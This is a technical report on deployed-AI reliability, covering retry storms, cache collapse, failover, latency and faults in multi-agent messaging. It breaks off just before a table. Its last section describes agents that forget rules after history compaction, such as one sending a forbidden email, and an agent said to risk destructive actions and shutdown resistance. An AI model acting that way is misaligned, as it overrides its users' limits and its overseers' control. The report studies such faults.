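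In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that raters would score poorly. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The reversed reward had presumably risen as expected, so a graph of it would have looked normal. The raters could have recognised the problem from the text, but they had no way to stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them one, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

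## Overload and delay

A deployed model with undamaged weights and working chips can still fail its users if its answers arrive too late. This usually starts when demand surges or a fault disables some of the machines, so that requests arrive faster than the machines can process them and a queue builds up.

### Why waiting times soar near capacity

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second, so that each one takes 10 milliseconds (ms) of work on average. If requests arrive at random moments and vary randomly in length, the average time from arrival to answer, in seconds, is

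1 / (capacity − demand)

| Requests per second | Average time to answer |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms |
| 80 | 50 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms |
| 99 | 1 second |

Random arrivals come in clumps, and the service can't use the idle time between clumps to get ahead. At low demand it clears each clump long before the next one arrives, but near capacity it is often still working on one clump when the next arrives.

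A fault that removes some capacity can therefore cause a disproportionate delay. At a demand of 80 requests per second, losing 15% of the capacity quadruples the average time from 50 to 200 ms. Losing 25% leaves a capacity of 75, and the queue then grows by five requests every second until someone repairs the fault.

A simple queue like this drains once the fault or surge is over and demand is below capacity. If the system can serve 20 more requests per second than arrive, it clears a backlog of 1,500 in 75 seconds.

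### How retries keep an overload going

Clients, the programs that send requests, usually resend a request if it gets no answer within a set time, called the timeout. Resending helps when a message is lost, but during an overload it adds work to a service that already has too much.

Suppose a service can process 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. Clients give up after 10 seconds and retry up to twice. For 15 seconds, demand rises to 200 requests per second, which leaves 1,500 requests in the queue, so a new request has to wait 15 seconds. Its client gives up after 10 seconds and sends a second copy, which joins the end of the queue. The service still processes the first copy, although the client is no longer waiting for the result. Soon every request times out. Although the surge is over, the service now receives 240 requests per second, made up of 80 new requests, 80 first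 retries and 80 second retries.

Engineers call this a metastable failure, one that keeps itself going after its trigger has passed. While every request times out, the queue shrinks only if demand falls below about 33 requests per second, a third of capacity. Between 33 and 100 requests per second, the service can work well or not at all, depending on what happened earlier. During the failure, its machines are fully busy, so a graph of their activity doesn't show that the work is useless.

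In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. They raised demand to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after demand had returned to 9.5, the queue was still full.

They then described the system by two numbers, the requests at the server and the requests waiting for a retry, and calculated the most likely change from each combination. Both numbers tend to fall when the queue is short and rise when it is long. The paper variously gives the turning point as about 65, 75 and 100 requests. The server can clear 90 requests in nine seconds, so the turning point is roughly the queue length at which the wait reaches the timeout.

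The simulated server recovered quickly when demand fell to 8 requests per second. By the arithmetic above, recovery should have required demand below 2.5 requests per second, because each request can produce four attempts. The simulated server probably recovered at higher demand because its queue is short, so waits stay close to the timeout and some requests still succeed.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to interactions between the parts. The client repeats a request until it gets an answer, and the server works through its queue. Each behavior is sensible on its own, but the retries lengthen the queue, and the longer queue causes more retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a cycle a metastable fault. In this report's terms, it is a dormant fault that a surge activates. The resulting failure doesn't always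 look like an overload; at one gaming platform, the number of active servers kept oscillating.

### Retries that start too late

An obvious remedy is to tell the server to cancel the work when a client gives up. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They sent prompts of about 12,000 tokens to a one-GPU server at 0.6 times its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 0.6 for 12 minutes. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, so even at the lower rate the load could reach 4 × 0.6, or 2.4 times capacity.

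Without retries, all three models Zhang and Wang tested recovered within the 12 minutes. With retries and no cancellation, no call from those 12 minutes got a complete answer within the 14 minutes they allowed. Cancellation raised the share of answered calls to between 13% and 38%, but service didn't recover in any run.

vLLM cancels a queued call when its client gives up after 120 seconds, so the wait settles at about 120 seconds, and a call that reaches the front has almost timed out. In detailed traces of one model, the typical retry started less than half a second before its client gave up. The GPU began to process the prompt, but vLLM then cancelled the call, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Calls that vLLM later cancelled accounted for 79 to 85% of all the prompt tokens the GPU processed.

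Recovery depended on the size of the surge. A surge to 1.5 times capacity left 54 seconds of work in the queue, and all three models recovered despite retries. A surge to twice capacity left 107 seconds of work, and two of the three recovered. None recovered from the largest surge, which left 182 seconds of work. Zhang and Wang ran the two smaller surges only once per model, but the results fit a recovery threshold near the 120-second timeout.

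Operators could easily misjudge such an overload. vLLM's prompt-token counter includes a prompt only once its first output token appears, so in the traced runs with cancellation it left out a third to half of the work. Software that adds machines based on this counter would add too few.

### Lost caches

Language models can also stay overloaded without any retries. An agent's history grows with every step, but with prefix caching, a server keeps the key-value cache from the previous step and processes only the new text. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that reading a history of 21,600 tokens took about 2 seconds without the cache and 0.15 seconds with it.

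The caches of all active agents share the GPU's memory. By Little's law, the average number of active agents is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each stays. If 0.035 agents arrive per second, about 8 are active when each takes 4 minutes, and 42 when each takes 20 minutes. The memory in Huang and Liu's main experiment could hold the histories of about 18 agents.

A burst of arrivals can therefore start a cycle. With more agents active, their cached histories no longer all fit in memory, so the server deletes the least recently used caches. When the agents that lost their caches take their next step, the server has to read their full histories again. Every step then takes longer, so agents stay active longer and even more of them compete for memory.

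Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests. Both runs in a pair had the same regular arrivals, but one also had five minutes of extra arrivals. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst collapsed, and it did not recover. The share of prompt tokens that came from the cache fell from about 95% to 12% or less, and over 100 agents were active at the end, compared with fewer than 10 in the other run. In two pairs both runs collapsed, so a chance cluster of regular arrivals can also cause a collapse. A restart can too, because it empties the cache. In one of five runs, deleting the cache and interrupting the running requests caused a collapse without any extra load.

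The collapse lasts as long as agents bring more work than the server can do without its cache. Huang and Liu measured about 78 seconds of computing per agent without the cache, so the server can keep up with at most 0.013 arrivals per second. The normal arrival rate was nearly three times that limit. When they lowered the rate after a collapse, the backlog shrank with 0.006 arrivals per second, stayed roughly level with 0.010 and grew with 0.014. Even at the lowest rate, the cache had not recovered after two hours.

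Evidence from a larger model was weaker because some of its runs collapsed without a burst. But Huang and Liu report that another team independently found the same failure on different hardware, where a ten-minute surge cut useful output by about 88% for the following hour.

### When everyone switches to the backup

Many companies send requests to a second model provider when the first one fails. This protects them from an outage only if the second provider can handle the extra load. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, moved 100 conversations at once to a backup that accepted only 15 requests per minute. The backup rejected nearly all of them, and the software retried every two seconds, which amounts to 3,000 requests per minute if every conversation keeps retrying. The backup stayed unavailable, and the software in between eventually crashed. In *Failure Atlas* (2026), Pandey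 and Singh describe a similar surge of retries after a brief server error, in which 25% of requests failed permanently.

Switching to a backup provider can also cause a silent failure. ContinuityBench tests whether the backup can still use what the user said earlier. The user mentions a fact, such as a favourite cuisine, and asks about it several messages later, just as the first provider fails. The backup answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases when the software forwarded the whole conversation, but never when it forwarded only the last message, even though ordinary monitoring counted each of those replies as a success.

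The score of zero was built into the test, because the backup had no way to know the answer. Pandey and Singh say that existing routing software forwards the same request to the backup, and in the usual format a request contains the whole conversation. The test therefore doesn't establish that the problem is common. Pandey and Singh work for a company that makes routing software.

### Spacing out and limiting retries

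Pandey and Singh's remedy for the storm is to wait longer after each failure and add a random amount. After *a* earlier retries, the wait in seconds is

*t* = min(30, 2ᵃ + *u*)

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait lasts one to two seconds and the third four to five. The random part keeps clients from all returning at the same instant, but it is small here, so 100 clients that fail together still return within about a second of each other at first. From the sixth wait on, all of them wait exactly 30 seconds. They then send about 200 requests per minute, far fewer than 3,000 but still more than 15. Pandey and Singh call this method sufficient, but their published results come from a different backup, because the original one's limit was too low for the test.

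Spacing out retries doesn't by itself reduce their number. If 80 requests arrive per second and each still leads to three attempts, the average load is 240 attempts per second. Longer waits help if the queue can drain in the meantime, which is presumably why they ended the retry storm in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' example. Zhang and Wang's clients also waited a random time before retrying, but only up to three seconds, and the overload continued.

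A retry budget directly limits the number of retries. Zhang and Wang's software allowed one retry for every ten first attempts and rejected the rest. In the earlier example, this would reduce the load from 240 to 88 requests per second, so the queue would shrink. In their tests, the budget restored service on all three models but didn't save many of the requests that had arrived during the surge.

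They also tried attaching each retry to the first attempt if that was still waiting or running. The retry creates no new work, and the client receives the original answer. This saved every call from the surge, though a third to half of them got their answers late. It failed when the server cancelled work as soon as a client left, because the retry then had nothing to attach to. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling fixed this. The method also requires all copies of a request to carry the same label and reach the same machine, and at least one popular client library does not add the label automatically.

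The table gives results for one model. The first row shows what happened with retries and no remedy.

| Remedy | Did service recover? | Surge calls eventually answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Attaching retries | Yes | 100% |
| Limit of 100 calls in vLLM | Yes | 41% |
| Limit of 100 calls, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |

A server can also keep retries in a separate queue and serve first attempts before them, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest. They argue that this can prevent the failure without making clients wait longer between attempts. To do this, the server must be able to tell retries from new requests.

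### Refusing new work and suspending old work

If a service that can handle 100 requests per second refuses new requests whenever 500 are waiting, no accepted request waits longer than about five seconds. If clients time out after 10 seconds, the service then spends its time on answers they still want. Refusing a request takes much less computation than answering it.

The limit on calls has to be well below the number the server can finish before the timeout. When Zhang and Wang set the limit at 338, the number of calls vLLM could finish in 120 seconds, service recovered in only half of the runs. A limit of 100 restored service quickly, but 477 calls failed in each run, nearly all of them from the surge.

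Serving the newest call first saved far more calls, though it seems unfair. The newest call has the most time left, so the server can usually finish it, while older calls time out and return as new ones. This worked with a limit of 100 calls and cancellation, but serving calls in order of arrival with the same limit did not restore service.

Refusing new work is much less effective after a cache collapse, because the agents already in the system keep pushing each other's caches out of memory. In seven of Huang and Liu's collapsed runs, refusing new agents restored service only once. Suspending some active agents between steps restored it all seven times, in under five minutes. The suspended agents stop sending requests, so the other agents' histories fit in memory and the server speeds up.

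Huang and Liu's controller adds up the lengths of the active histories. It admits agents until their histories fill 75% of the memory and suspends some when the total exceeds 95%. Limiting the number of agents instead worked equally well when all agents were alike, but failed in all three runs when their histories varied in length. Suspension makes users wait longer. Agents that arrived in the 20 minutes after the rescue began took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes in healthy runs. In some tests with the larger model, the queue kept growing even after the cache recovered, because demand exceeded the server's full capacity.

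### Cheaper answers

A service can also do less work for each request. Microsoft's search engine Bing uses a system called HiLO to decide when to do this (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026). For example, a ranking model can examine fewer documents, or the search engine can reuse older stored results.

Bing's services previously made these decisions separately. In one incident, a new feature increased the number of calls to a shared model, and a surge lasting less than ten minutes then overloaded the model in one data centre. The model's service protected itself by reducing its work, but the programs that depended on it kept calling it. Bing's relevance score fell by 1.11 points. The share of repeated searches that gave identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took over four hours to recover.

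HiLO instead moves the whole product between six states, from full service to the most reduced. Each state sets how much work each participating service does. Teams first test the reductions in their own services, then adjust the services that depend on one another, and finally try each state on a small share of users. While Bing is running, the services report how busy they are, and HiLO chooses a state every two minutes. If HiLO fails, each service falls back on its own rules, which also have to handle surges too short for HiLO to react to.

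In January 2026, HiLO managed nine surges. The largest drop in relevance was 0.425 points, at 2.38 times the usual peak traffic, which was within Microsoft's target of less than 0.5. The events differed from the earlier incident in cause as well as in Bing's response, so HiLO may not account for all of the apparent improvement. In planned tests at about twice the usual peak, relevance fell by only 0.05 points in one data centre and 0.02 in another without HiLO, and did not fall in either with it. There were also fewer empty result pages with HiLO. The tests suggest that HiLO helps, but by less than the comparison with the incident implies. Risvik and colleagues caution that the tests were short and that load rose slowly.

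The relevance score also doesn't reflect everything users lose. In experiments, a measure of how often users saw fresh content fell by about 11% in one of the two mildest reduced states and by 14 to 15% in the other. Mobile users in the mildest state reworded their searches 3.5% more often.

Successful degradation can also hide a lasting problem. Several data centres once entered reduced states every day for over two weeks because a model had too little capacity, while the normal quality measures looked fine. The team now tracks how often, how deeply and how long Bing degrades, and treats unusual degradation as an incident in itself. During maintenance elsewhere, another data centre switched back and forth between states for hours until engineers added capacity. Holding the reduced state longer would have prevented this, but Microsoft preferred to return to full quality whenever it could,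 partly for revenue.

Designing the states often took weeks or months of coordination between teams, and one service with over 90,000 small workflows took three months to analyze.

### When a late answer is a wrong one

A steering command computed from an old camera image may be wrong by the time it takes effect. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) measured how much delay a simulated car could tolerate. A neural network drove the car through two towns using images from a single camera, and they delayed each of the network's commands by a fixed time.

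| Delay | Routes completed | Runs with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | 92–100% | 0–25% |
| 200 ms | 0–8% | 83–100% |

The ranges cover two versions of the network, each at two image resolutions. Collisions increased sharply at about 150 ms. Each configuration had only 12 runs, so 92% is 11 successes and 8% is one, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Weng and Yun give the stopping distance as

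*d* = *v*²/(2*b*) + *vL*

where *v* is the speed, *b* the braking deceleration and *L* the delay. At 10 metres per second, increasing the delay from 100 to 200 ms adds one metre. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car would need 12 metres instead of 11. This gradual increase doesn't explain the sudden collapse. Late steering is a likelier cause. If the car drifts to the left, the correction arrives late and is still turning the wheels after the car has returned to the middle of its lane. The car then overshoots to the right, and the next correction is late too.

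For delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun also set the interval between new commands equal to the delay. At 200 ms, the car therefore received corrections later and less often, and it is unclear from the results how much each change contributed.

In a real car, the delay varies from moment to moment. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) examines the causes in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The software can't detect a sudden hazard until the next sensor reading. Separate programs then detect objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path. If one program is still processing earlier data, the new data has to wait.

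Heavy traffic gives several of these programs more work at the same time, and they compete for the same processors and memory. All of them can then slow down just when the car most needs to react quickly. A fault that disabled or slowed a processor would presumably slow them even in light traffic. The software can also delay urgent information unnecessarily. Apollo's detector passes on its results only after it has processed every object in an image, so processing harmless objects can delay the results for a car that is about to cut in.

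A system with a safe average delay can still react too slowly in the worst case. Apollo took 74 ms on average and 203 ms in the worst case. Liu and colleagues estimated that it had to react within 622 ms to a braking car 10 metres ahead at 20 kilometres per hour, but within 160 ms in one scenario where something suddenly emerged from behind an obstacle. Apollo's worst-case delay exceeded the 160 ms limit, although its average met both. Liu and colleagues reduced the worst case to 124 ms by giving urgent objects a faster path and sharing the processors more flexibly.

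Answers that take less computation can also help. Weng and Yun's network runs faster on smaller images but misses more traffic lights. They had the car use small images on most of the route and switch to full resolution near traffic lights. With delays of up to 100 ms, there were 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 when the car used small images throughout, and there were no collisions. The simulator told the software where the lights were, so a real car would need a reliable map.

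A car can't always wait for help, because remote staff can have a backlog too, as happened when confirmation requests from Waymo's driverless cars piled up. A car that can no longer react in time needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the late answers, such as a minimal-risk manoeuvre that stops it at the roadside.

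## Lost, late and incomplete messages between agents

Agents in a team depend on each other's messages, as the programs in a self-driving car do. A message that has lost part of its content is harder to detect than a late or missing one, because it may still look complete.

### What agents send each other

In a typical team, one agent plans the work, another carries it out and a third checks the result. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of message between such agents. A request is an instruction to an agent. An observation is the result of an action, such as a table from a website. Evidence is a finding that one agent passes to another to check or act on.

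Computer networks have long had ways to handle faulty messages. The sender adds a checksum, a number computed from the content, and the receiver recomputes it to detect damage. The sender also numbers the packets, so the receiver can detect a missing one from the gap in the sequence, and the sender transmits it again. Programs can also require a fixed format. If an invoice record must have fields for the amount, the currency and the bank account, the program rejects a record that lacks one.

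Agents often write to each other in ordinary language, which has no fixed form, so the receiver may not notice when part of a message is missing. Suppose an agent writes, "The invoice is for €1,840. The supplier has a new bank account, so look it up before paying." A bug in the team's software cuts off the second sentence before the message is sent. Every packet arrives, and the checksum matches the shortened text. The remaining sentence is correct and grammatical, and the next agent pays the supplier's old account.

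To see how network faults appear to an agent, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the connection in 3,600 runs. They recorded no symptom at the receiving agent in 36% of the runs. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept damaged content, presumably because the network's checks worked. When they added a fixed delay, the message arrived late in 58.3% of runs and a timeout occurred in the other 41.7%. Lost packets and reset connections also caused timeouts, so an agent can't infer the cause from the timeout alone.

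### Nearly 16,000 faults

The main experiment in *When Messages Go Wrong* put faults directly into the agents' messages. The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Zhou and colleagues ran each task three times with each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen) in each of three layouts:

- In the sequential layout, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision.
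- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor sends the request to a worker, receives the evidence and decides.
- The flat layout is the sequential one with an extra line that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

Each faulted run had one of six faults: the request was lost, or the evidence was lost, late, incomplete, altered, or replaced by an outdated copy. The study comprises over 29,000 runs, including runs without faults and side experiments.

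In 15,882 runs, the team got far enough for the fault to occur, and 80.2% of these failed. The failure rate varied little by type of fault, from 73.4% for messages that timed out to 85.5% for incomplete ones, but how visible the failures were varied much more. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
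| Altered evidence | 26.3% |
| Outdated evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence, or missed deadline | 0% |

Incomplete evidence alone accounted for about 70% of the silent failures. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three pieces of evidence the task required, and the log recorded no problem.

### Information that an agent can get again

In the website-administration tasks, the harm from a lost message depends on what the team can still do afterwards. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek on tasks that the same team had solved in a clean run.

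| Layout | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker repeatedly opens pages and reads tables. If one table goes missing, the worker may open the page again or find the same information elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which an observation had disappeared. The worker later received another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which it received no other table failed.

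The worker has finished looking things up by the time it sends its evidence. When that evidence was lost instead, in the same 110 cases, no agent called a tool again and every run failed. The worker's history still contained the information, but no agent asked for it.

No team in any layout solved a forum, software or office task after a request or observation was lost, even when the loss came earlier in the task. Zhou and colleagues found no later step in which an agent obtained the information again. A single lost message therefore made the whole task fail, which is a collapse on a small scale.

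A larger model didn't necessarily cope better. When an observation was lost in the sequential layout, the larger Qwen model solved 35.4% of the administration tasks that it had solved without a fault, and the smaller one solved 75.9% of its own set. The comparison is rough because the larger model's set may have included harder tasks.

### One path or two

Across all faults, teams with the flat layout solved 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical layout. The overall failure rate of 80.2% is the average of the three layouts' failure rates. It would have been 47% if Zhou and colleagues had tested only the flat layout, and about 97% if they had tested only the other two.

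The flat layout did better because its extra line gives the worker's evidence a second route to the deciding agent. The experiment damaged the evidence on only one route, and the copy on the other dated from before the fault, so the deciding agent always had intact evidence as well. Compared with the sequential layout, the extra line raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points when evidence was lost and by 42.3 when it was altered. It raised the rate by less than one point when the fault came earlier, as with lost requests and lost or altered observations.

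The choice of faults therefore inflated the lead. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence, where the extra line helps. Only two of the five faults in the previous paragraph do, and the average gain across those five is about 22 points rather than 50. That is still a large gain for one additional message, but an operator whose requests often disappear would benefit little.

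The extra line also does little to prevent silent failures. In a matched set of runs, the sequential layout failed 94.6% of the time and the flat layout 32.1%, but silent failures occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs. Over half of the flat layout's failures were therefore silent. Presumably the deciding agent often relied on the damaged copy even though it also had the intact one.

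Changing the model helped much less than changing the layout. On 1,408 faults that all the teams had in common, switching to another model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. A better model can't use information that never reaches it, so the choice of model mattered more in the flat layout, where the information does arrive. Faults there caused 36.8% of previously solved tasks to fail with one model and 61.6% with another, compared with about 97% in the other two layouts whatever the model.

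An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), ranked the layouts differently. When one agent in each team was made to produce errors, hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, flat teams 10.5% and linear (sequential) teams 23.7%. But the two studies use the layout names differently. In the earlier study's hierarchical teams, several agents work on the same problem and a higher agent compares their answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor has one worker and receives one version. Both results make sense if a second, independent source for the same information protects a team.

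The tasks may also have influenced Huang and colleagues' ranking. They tested two teams per layout, and one linear and one flat team did only programming, where a faulty agent did the most damage. Both hierarchical teams also did mathematics, translation and text evaluation, where the damage was smaller. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

Messages between agents add risk, so a team's benefits have to outweigh that risk. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides a team's error rate by that of a single agent, so a value above 1 means coordination causes more errors than it prevents. In Huang and colleagues' tests, teams with no faulty members scored about 5 points higher than a single agent, but one faulty member could lower a team's score to the single agent's level or below.

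### Right answers that count as failures

Zhou and colleagues sometimes counted a run as a success only if the expected evidence had reached the deciding agent. In the forum task with three missing pieces of evidence, the run therefore counted as a failure even though the team gave the right answer.

This rule probably explains some extreme results. With the flat layout, incomplete evidence made every software task fail, while altered evidence made only 3.1% fail. Removing a required piece of evidence automatically breaks the rule, even if the agents' program is unharmed. In shopping, altered evidence caused more failures (99.6% of tasks) than incomplete evidence (53.0%). Zhou and colleagues note that the action on the shop's website may already have succeeded by the time the fault changed the evidence. In that case, the customer would have the right order even though the team's record of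 it was wrong.

A strict rule is reasonable because an agent that pays the right amount without seeing the approval has been lucky, and an auditor would object. But a user who cares only about the answer would have seen a failure rate below 80.2%, though the totals don't show how far below.

### Resending and checking

Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. One resends a request that has had no effect and ignores duplicates, so a repeated request doesn't cause a second payment. The other compares the evidence with a list of what it should contain and fetches it again if anything is missing or inconsistent.

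Without protection, 106 runs failed. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates prevented 72 of these failures, and checking the evidence prevented the other 34. Resending can't help when an incomplete message has already arrived, because the sender detects no problem, and checking only works once there is a message to check. With both protections, the teams succeeded in every run under the five faults tested.

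Checking also revealed errors that the success rates did not show. In one test, the flat teams completed every task without checking, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted faulty evidence. The extra line had masked the error. With checking, the success rate stayed at 100% and no agent accepted faulty evidence.

The protection works only if an intact source remains. Zhou and colleagues altered the evidence in 18 sequential runs, and all 18 failed without protection. With both kinds of protection, all 18 succeeded when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none succeeded when it also altered the evidence that the team fetched again. Flat teams withstood this wider fault because they had an extra line, but all 18 of their runs failed when the fault reached that line too. A bug in the worker's own software would have the same effect, because it would damage the evidence before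 it was sent along separate routes.

Fetching evidence again only after a failed check, rather than every time, saved two web requests per clean run, or 13 to 15% of the total. Writing the list of required items is harder. A company knows what an invoice must contain, but a planner that sends an agent to research an unfamiliar question can't specify in advance what a complete answer would include.

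Huang and colleagues added an agent that reviews and corrects messages, and instructed the other agents to challenge what they receive. This needs no list, and it recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable teams. But the reviewer is also a language model and, like the verifier in the forum task, has difficulty when a message reads well and shows no sign that part of it is missing.

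### Agreement with unreliable members

An agent with a lasting defect can also be Byzantine and send different messages to different agents. Lamport and colleagues showed that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. They derived this limit from the case of three generals, who cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose six agents could tolerate two faulty ones. Three computers could then each act as two agents. One faulty computer would control only two of the six agents, so the three computers could tolerate one faulty computer, which the three-general case rules out.

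With four agents, the method takes two rounds. Suppose one agent reads an invoice and sends the amount to the other three, which then tell each other what they received. If the first agent is faulty and sends them 100, 200 and 300, all three receivers end up with the same three numbers. They can then agree on 200 by applying the same rule, such as taking the middle number. If the first agent works correctly and sends 1,840, but one receiver passes on a false number, the other two each have 1,840 twice and a false number once, so the majority value is correct.

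The number of messages the method needs grows quickly. It takes 9 messages for four members and one fault, 156 for seven members and two faults, and 3,609 for ten members and three. It also assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing one. A network that loses or shortens messages violates the first assumption. The group can still treat the sender of a damaged message as faulty, but that sender then counts toward the number of faults the group can tolerate.

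Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of language-model agents often tolerate more faulty agents than the classical limit allows. They let seven agents exchange answers to ten mathematics questions. Six were "Byzantine", three times the limit, yet the fully connected team settled on the right answer to nine questions.

The six faulty agents, however, ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used by the seventh, and they were trying to answer correctly. Before the discussion, 63% of the team's individual answers were right. Even if the stronger agent made no mistakes, the other six must have been right about 57% of the time. The classical limit covers the worst possible behaviour, so this result doesn't contradict it.

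A second set of ten questions gives better evidence that discussion helps. These were harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Only 27% of the first answers were right, but the fully connected team got eight of the ten right after discussion. The weaker agents apparently recognised a better answer when they saw it. When the agents were linked in a chain and received messages only from their neighbours, the team got two right. Zheng and colleagues had chosen the questions to separate the strong model from the weak one, and each question accounts for 10 percentage points of the score.

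They also built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. A small classifier reads each model's activations and estimates whether the model's answer is right. With this method, the teams got every question right in every arrangement. When the agents instead stated their own confidence, the fully connected team got only three of the ten harmless questions right. A fully Byzantine agent could also claim to be certain.

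Agents can also fail to agree when none of them is faulty. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of these numbers within 50 rounds. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs, but in only 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although none were.

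When Berdoz and colleagues added agents instructed to disrupt the group, the group agreed even less often, but it rarely settled on a wrong number. Most runs ended because time ran out, which is at least a visible failure. Voting on a leader's proposal can stall in a similar way. Jo and Park (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that each faulty leader wastes a round, and several in a row can cause a long delay. In their method, the agents evaluate all the answers at once instead.

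An ordinary program would have done far better than the language models at agreeing on a number in Berdoz and colleagues' game. Every agent had to send the same message to all the others, so they all saw the same proposals. With no faulty agents, a program that always picks the lowest proposal would have reached agreement in the first round every time. This suggests leaving the agreement to conventional software wherever possible and using language models only to produce the proposals.

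In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a filtering program that removed the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before each agent chose its next number. If the proposals are 2, 20, 21, 22 and 49 and *f* is 1, the agent sees only 20, 21 and 22. With 15 honest agents and two faulty ones, well within the classical limit, the group agreed in every trial with the filter. Without it, the group agreed in between 0 and 80% of trials, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. Each setting had only ten trials, but the difference is large.

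The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of faulty agents. Anand and Pappas set *f* to 6 when the true number was 0, 2 or 4, and the group agreed every time. The filter even worked with more faulty agents than the classical limit allows, because the faulty agents always proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. It could miss a faulty agent that proposed numbers from the middle of the range.

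Sorting works for numbers, but a written plan has no highest or lowest value. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the filter to language by having the receiving agent rate its confidence in each message and discard those with the lowest ratings. A language model makes this judgement too, and it could still give a high rating to a fluent message with a sentence missing.

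## Lost and corrupted memory in long-running agents

Each step of a single agent's work relies on text from earlier steps, much as agents working together rely on each other's messages. When software shortens that text during a long task, an instruction can disappear as easily as a sentence in a message between two agents.

### What an agent can remember

The history that the software sends to the model at every step must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window with 7,000 short facts about drugs, and the model answered every test question about them correctly. With 8,000 facts, the prompt was too long, and the request failed before the model could process it.

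Software can keep an agent below this limit by letting it save notes, such as its plan and the facts it has found, in a file or database outside the window. Software can also compact the history once it reaches a set length, usually by having a language model summarize it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports that some developers trigger compaction at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, far below what current models can hold, because shorter histories are cheaper to process.

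Developers design these summaries to keep the task going, so the summaries tend to include the current goal and the latest results but omit instructions that haven't been relevant recently. In Chen's example, a company forbids its agent to send email to outsiders, and the agent refuses to send a contract to an external lawyer. As the agent continues working, the software compacts the history into a summary that describes the work but leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the agent sends the contract.

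The fault here is a compaction step that can drop rules, the error is a summarized history that lacks the rule, and the failure is sending the forbidden email. The error has no effect until someone asks for something the rule forbids. Until then, the agent works as well as before because the summary contains everything the task needs.

In February 2026, an agent belonging to the AI researcher Summer Yue lost an instruction to confirm before acting. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites Yue for the danger that an agent will take destructive actions, ignore its user's constraints and resist shutdown after compaction has discarded a safety instruction. The paper's one-sentence account doesn't describe the damage or explain how anyone established that compaction was the cause, so the case is better evidence that agents can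 lose safety instructions outside a laboratory than of how they lose them.

### How often agents break a rule they have lost

Chen measured the effect with nine tasks. In each, the agent received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then received a request that it would normally fulfil by breaking the rule. Five of the rules were company policies that no model could guess, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The other four were general safety norms, such as not deleting data from a live database. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule.

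Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition, for 27 runs per model. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

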